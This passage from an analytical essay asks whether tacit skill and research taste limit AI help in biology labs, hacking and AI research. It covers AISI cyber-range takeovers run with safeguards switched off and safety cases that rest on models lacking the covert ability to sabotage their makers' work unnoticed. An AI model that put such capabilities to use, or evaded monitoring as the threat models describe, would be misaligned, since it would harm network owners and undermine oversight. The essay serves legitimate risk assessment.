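Unusually, people made numerical predictions about the outcome of the Active Site trial beforehand. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) what percentage of each trial group would complete the core tasks. The table gives the median answers.

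| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate estimates. Experienced people may forget how much they once had to learn, as did the physicists who thought the atomic bomb would be easy to design. There were few virologists, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the ranking could be partly luck. Still, the result counts against the idea that people with a tacit skill exaggerate how hard it is for others.

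Forecasters made the opposite mistake on the written tests, where Parry and colleagues remark that models' scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected. Someone who had predicted the scores correctly would probably have overestimated the models' help in the trial by even more, since it is natural to infer from better scores that a model will help more at the bench.

After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They expected 7 per cent of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11 per cent in 2030. These completion rates now look low, because forecasters gave them before the reanalysis attributed so many failures to planning. If 25 per cent of people with AI and 5 per cent without it completed the tasks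 in a repeat, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent.

### Laboratories that take requests

An AI system that operates the equipment itself does not depend on a beginner's manual skill. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, takes a request in ordinary language, and its AI agents plan the experiment and run the instruments. In demonstrations it improved a process for making DNA, and it stored a digital message in DNA and read it back. According to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, replenished supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. None of the demonstrations involved living cells or animals.

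The person making the request may need little skill, but only because skilled people have already built the laboratory. For now this limits the danger, since someone without such a laboratory would need experts to build one, though someone who gained access to an existing one would not. AutoDNA tests its instructions in a simulation before running them, which can catch a mistake such as measuring a sample that isn't there. It does not check whether anyone should do the experiment, and Turner argues that such laboratories need to screen requests and control who can make them.

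OpenAI connected GPT-5 to another automated laboratory, run by Ginkgo Bioworks. The model designed recipes for making proteins without living cells, and machines tested them. According to DeepTech深科技, the cost of making a given amount of protein fell by about 40 per cent after six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes. Separately, OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. So a model can improve on existing methods as well as repeat them, at least where each attempt gives a clear measurement.

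Real equipment proved much harder than simulation in a broader test. Researchers at 13 laboratories gave seven models control of automated equipment at two sites and recorded 4,079 real experiments. Most were harmless exercises in mixing liquids to reach a target colour or acidity. According to DeepTech深科技, GPT-5.5 scored about 91 out of 100 on the simulated mixing tasks and 16 on the real ones. In the hardest task, with eight ingredients, none of 54 runs met the strict target. When the models measured out sticky resins, their combined success rate fell from 87 to 33 per cent as the resins got thicker.

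The researchers also secretly introduced a small error into the equipment's measurements partway through some runs. An experienced technician might sense that something was wrong with the machine. The models got back on target in 12 of 20 such runs, but Gemini, which had done best at finding recipes, failed all three of its runs. Claude suspected a change, repeated an old recipe and got a different result, but it kept combining data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. However, most tasks allowed only twelve rounds, and the tests do not show how well people would have done under the same limits.

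People also have to check an automated laboratory's reported findings. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a 2023 paper reporting that A-Lab, a materials laboratory, had made dozens of new substances within days. The paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

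### The trial nobody has run

No published trial has measured whether current AI helps people with some laboratory training do difficult work in a wet lab. The wet-lab trials used beginners, and the trials with experts produced only written plans. Yet people who can already handle samples may gain the most from AI help. A useful trial would give such people an unfamiliar but harmless project and randomly assign them the internet alone or the internet with AI. It would record their plans separately from their bench work, so that researchers would not have to reconstruct the causes of failure from notebooks later.

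It would also be valuable to repeat the beginners' trial with newer models, because the models it tested are now well over a year old. The repeat would need more participants or easier tasks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 12 per cent, it would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in the first trial.

A piece written for METR recommends running such trials about every six months and starting now to design trials for experts. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than one well-known written test, so money is not the main obstacle. But the work is slow. A team of four spent more than a year on the first trial, and AI companies released four leading models while the participants were still in the laboratory. Trials with experts will be harder because there are fewer people to recruit and success is difficult to define in work that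 nobody has done before.

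## Do hacking and research depend on intuition that machines lack?

Breaking into a computer network or deciding which experiment to run next takes no manual skill. But people who do this work well often say they go by instinct, and most of what they describe is the judgement argument again. A large program has too many places to look for a mistake, and a field of research has too many questions to ask, so experts rely on a sense of which few are promising. Whether machines can acquire a substitute for that sense matters for safety, because hacking can do great harm and an AI system that did its own research might improve faster than people could check it.

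### The hacker's instinct

Companies such as Bugcrowd and HackerOne run programmes that pay independent hackers to find security weaknesses before criminals do. Bugcrowd's *Hackers Say Generative AI Unlikely to Replace Human Cybersecurity Skills* (2023) reports that 72 per cent of hackers believed AI would not replace human creativity in this work. Computer Weekly, covering the same survey, wrote that AI "doesn't stand a chance" of replicating that creativity, which is a stronger claim than the hackers had made.

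In TechRadar's *Rising AI threats are making firms turn back to human intelligence*, HackerOne's chief hacking officer, Chris Evans, commented on the company's 2024 report, saying that even the most sophisticated automation "can't match the ingenuity of human intelligence". The Stack reported that Katie Moussouris, who oversaw the first bug bounty programmes at Microsoft and the Pentagon, told a San Francisco conference in March 2026 that finding weaknesses still needs the human touch. She also urged security researchers to fight for their place in the process, so she can't have been sure that employers would keep needing them. Evans and Bugcrowd may be right, but both had a commercial interest in human hackers.

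NCC Group, a security firm, considers human judgement "structurally irreplaceable" for combining several minor flaws into a serious attack, because the hacker has to imagine a sequence that nobody has imagined before. SANS, which trains security staff, says senior researchers developed such judgement by spending years taking programs apart by hand. The repetition gave them a memory and an instinct for when a finding is probably real and when a small bug might become serious.

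This is a believable account of how people learn to hack, but like the body argument, it doesn't show that a machine needs the same thing. The instinct serves partly to sort real weaknesses from false alarms, and a computer can often do this by trying the attack on a test system. An AI tool called XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's American leaderboard with 285 reported weaknesses. In NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, the project's leader, attributes this to checking each finding with conventional software, and advises against trusting a language model's report that it has found a weakness. SANS was right that somebody or something must check the output, but the checker need not be a person with instincts.

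Experts' instincts also miss things. In APNIC's *The day after the zero-days* (2026), a researcher with thirty years' experience describes how code he added to the operating system OpenBSD in 1998 contained an error that could crash the machine. He had reviewed the code himself, and experts examine OpenBSD's code unusually closely, but nobody noticed the error for 27 years, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos found it in April 2026. This shows that a machine can find a flaw that experts have missed for years, though one bug can't show that the model reads code better than experts in general.

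By then, opinion in the field was shifting. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran security researcher, had published a forecast in March 2026 that AI would take over much of the search for weaknesses. *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition* (2026) quotes his remark that he had tried the idea on other veterans and "not one disagreed with the direction". HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in McKinsey's *HackerOne CEO Kara Sprague on how AI is reshaping cybersecurity* that models can now build working attacks that chain several weaknesses together, an ability NCC Group had attributed only to people.

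In TechFinitive's *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris*, she says companies are rehiring people because humans are proving cheaper and better than AI at finding weaknesses and judging their severity.

### Networks built to be broken into

The best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and asks a model to take one over without human help. The table shows the main results from April to December 2026.

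| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended company | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
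| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Mythos figures come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* (2026). The Last Ones was a weak test of creativity, because AISI had built a weak route into the network for models to find. Zero Energy had no such route, so the models had to find a way in that its builders had not planned. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, and that the network followed many of the best practices for defence.

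GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. Its fastest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute, which had designed the range, expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

Twelve successes out of twelve are fairly strong evidence of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would manage that only about one time in twenty. But the conditions favoured the attacker. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute had switched off the safeguards that stop the public from using the models this way. Nobody was defending the network during the attack, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than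 AISI had intended.

The absence of defenders probably matters most, because an alert security team might notice an intruder moving around a company's network for fifteen hours and shut it out. The extra access makes the test weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than about taking over a network once inside. Even with both advantages, the models showed originality, since they still had to find and connect weaknesses that nobody had planted.

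Results on real software are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real systems, of which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. That is a large improvement, but the newer model still failed more than three in five.

These results refute the claim that machines cannot construct a new attack on their own. They don't show that machines do this better than the best people, or that companies no longer need human judgement. NCC Group also argues that only people can tell which weaknesses matter to a particular organisation, and none of these tests measured whether machines can. Defenders need this judgement to decide what to repair first. A machine without it could still help attackers, who may need only one weakness that works.

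### Research taste

Scientists call the sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing "research taste". A researcher with good taste drops a hopeless line of work early and spots the odd result that deserves another month of work. Few can explain how they do it, and students mostly learn it by working with someone who has it.

Taste has become important in forecasts about AI because companies now use AI to develop AI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports on an essay in which Anthropic said this might lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build and improve their successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026) cites company figures that Claude writes 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 per cent before its programming tool, Claude Code, appeared, and that each person now produces about eight times as much code.

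Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Suppose researchers spend a fifth of their time deciding what to do and the rest doing it. If AI makes the doing k times as fast but leaves the deciding alone, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/k).

If execution becomes 10 times as fast (k = 10), research as a whole goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if execution took no time, research would go only five times as fast, because people would still need the same time to make decisions. Someone who thinks machines lack taste can therefore accept every claim about machines writing code and still expect the acceleration to level off.

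If people let a machine with poor taste choose experiments, they may lose more than they gain. Suppose one in five of an expert's experiments teaches something useful, but only one in twenty of the machine's. The machine then has to run four times as many experiments to learn as much. That hardly matters when an experiment takes a minute on a laptop, but it matters a great deal when each one occupies thousands of scarce chips for a week.

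The best argument for human taste is that it would be hard to learn from examples. The consequences of choosing a research direction may take years to appear, and by then many other things have affected the outcome. Published papers mostly record what worked, so they leave out the abandoned ideas and the reasons for abandoning them. Ideas that work in small AI models sometimes fail in large ones, and few people have run enough large experiments to know which. AlphaGo Zero played five million games of Go in three days, but a machine can't complete research projects at anything like that rate. This is the data-and-hardware argument again, and it supports the claim that machines won't acquire research taste soon much better than the claim that they never will.

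Anthropic's essay also describes taste and judgement as the main thing people still contribute. It acknowledges that models might not acquire taste simply by getting larger, but calls this unlikely because every ability the company can measure has kept improving along the same curve. That argument is reasonable for things like code quality but weaker for taste, which nobody measures well.

A machine might also need less taste than people do. If it can carry out fifty ideas in the time a person takes for one, it can find the bad ones by trying them. AI research is also easier to learn from than most sciences, because the experiments run on computers and many produce a score.

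### Doing research and directing it

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. In June, METR (2026) summarised the results and reported that AI agents were completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, in areas where progress is easy to verify, such as finding security weaknesses. The agents were significantly weaker at other work.

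Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview included a machine-learning problem with an unpublished solution. The model tested hypotheses and tracked down errors competently but did not rediscover the final insight, though it had little time and might have succeeded with more. Around the same date, Anthropic said that AI was still far from doubling the pace of its progress, and that the gains came mostly from carrying out engineering work rather than from research judgement. Similarly, in the test on biology laboratories' decisions, models seldom picked the right next experiment.

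Some signs suggest that AI has since taken on more of the direction, but they are hard to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list of Anthropic's recent actions, including the claim that Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that this was ordinary business. The figure would be good evidence about taste if "leads" meant that Claude decided what to investigate, but it would be evidence only about execution if Claude did most of the work on tasks that someone had assigned.

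Outsiders cannot easily find out whether research depends on intuition that machines lack. Anthropic showed METR a great deal of internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

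### Solving a problem and choosing one

Mathematics separates the two parts of research more clearly. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn papers. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reports that about 45 per cent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

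In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and colleagues had used as an example of an unpredictable result. The same month, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The problem had been open for decades. In a blog post about the result, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The three researchers checked, simplified and clarified the work.

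The argument that machines lack the necessary judgement fails for finding proofs, much as it did for finding moves in Go. Finding proofs had seemed to need intuition as much as any work did, because a proof can start in countless ways, nearly all of which lead nowhere, and mathematicians have long said that they feel their way towards the right one.

The results are much weaker evidence about whether machines can choose problems well. Mathematicians had agreed that the Riemann hypothesis was important long before any machine worked on it, and people put together OpenAI's 4,000 problems. In each case the model received a definite question, and a proof-checking program or anyone patient enough could tell whether it had answered, but no program can check whether a question is worth asking.

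Part of taste is guessing which problems can be solved, and attempting many problems can replace this skill. A mathematician who can attempt three problems a year must choose them carefully. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 per cent of the problems it received, and nobody had to predict which ones. The other part of taste is knowing which answers matter, and having more answers may make this harder. Aaronson writes that an AI-assisted paper by Yupan Liu, on what a quantum computer can prove in a short exchange of messages, would have been a top result of 2025, yet he had almost forgotten it days after it appeared.

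AI research lies between these two cases. Some of it consists of set problems with a score, such as making a model run faster without losing accuracy, but some does not, such as deciding that people should build a new kind of model or that a popular test no longer measures anything useful. Evidence from mathematics suggests that machines will quickly take over the first kind of work, and that alone could speed up research considerably.

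### Safe because it cannot

Companies that assess the dangers of their own models often argue that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They describe how a model could cause one, work out what abilities that would require, and test whether the model has them. If it falls well short, they conclude that the risk is low. This reasoning is attractive because it works whatever the model's aims are. If a model cannot sabotage its makers' work without getting caught, they do not need to know whether it would try.

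Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses several kinds of argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. Its first main claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the abilities they would need to do harm unnoticed. Other claims concern the models' aims and the measures meant to catch bad behaviour. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, including that the models' covert abilities may be stronger than it believes and that abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

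METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared in October. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

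The most reassuring part of the case was therefore also the part most likely to stop being true. If the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing no longer applies, even if the safeguards are no worse. Better safeguards could replace that reason, but someone would have to show that they work.

In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. It found the company's evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because its own tests indicated that the model was incapable of such research in key fields. Its 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage report had also relied partly on the models' limits.

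By November that margin had narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

A sound claim of this kind about hacking can quickly go out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which was good evidence about that model. Within the same year, OpenAI's next two leading models succeeded in every completed run.

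### What a claim about tacit skill has to specify

If a company argues that its model lacks the research taste to dangerously accelerate AI research, the company needs to specify which harm that rules out. A lack of taste might prevent the model from running a research programme alone, but people could supply the taste and leave the rest to the model. In the example above, that arrangement made research 3.6 times as fast. METR made a similar objection in May, saying Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated.

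The company also has to show that the skill is necessary. A program that can test thousands of possibilities may not need instinct to find weaknesses, though a hacker working by hand may well need it. Assessors should therefore test the model with many quick attempts, other software and a human partner, to see whether these could make up for the missing skill. They should also switch off any safeguards that an attacker might get round, as AISI did.

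"Creativity" and "taste" are too vague to test until someone says what would count as having them. OpenAI has done this for hacking by defining its highest risk level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. People can argue about "many" and "well-protected", but test results can still count against a claim that a model meets the definition. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models reach this level. A comparable definition of taste might be based on how often experts, without knowing the source, prefer a model's proposed experiments to a good researcher's, and how often each set of experiments turns out to be useful.

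A failed test should come with a margin of error as well. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent by the usual 95 per cent standard. An attacker with five independent attempts would then succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.74⁵ ≈ 0.78.

Ten failures are much less reassuring about an intruder who can keep trying at $168 per attempt than they may be about an accident that can happen only once.

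Finally, the claim needs a date and a list of the models it covers. An assessor cannot check "never", and "not by existing methods" does not cover a method that a laboratory might try next month. A usable claim would be that a named model, with named tools and a stated budget, falls short of a stated level by a stated amount. The company would have to repeat the test for each more capable model before giving it access to anything it could damage.
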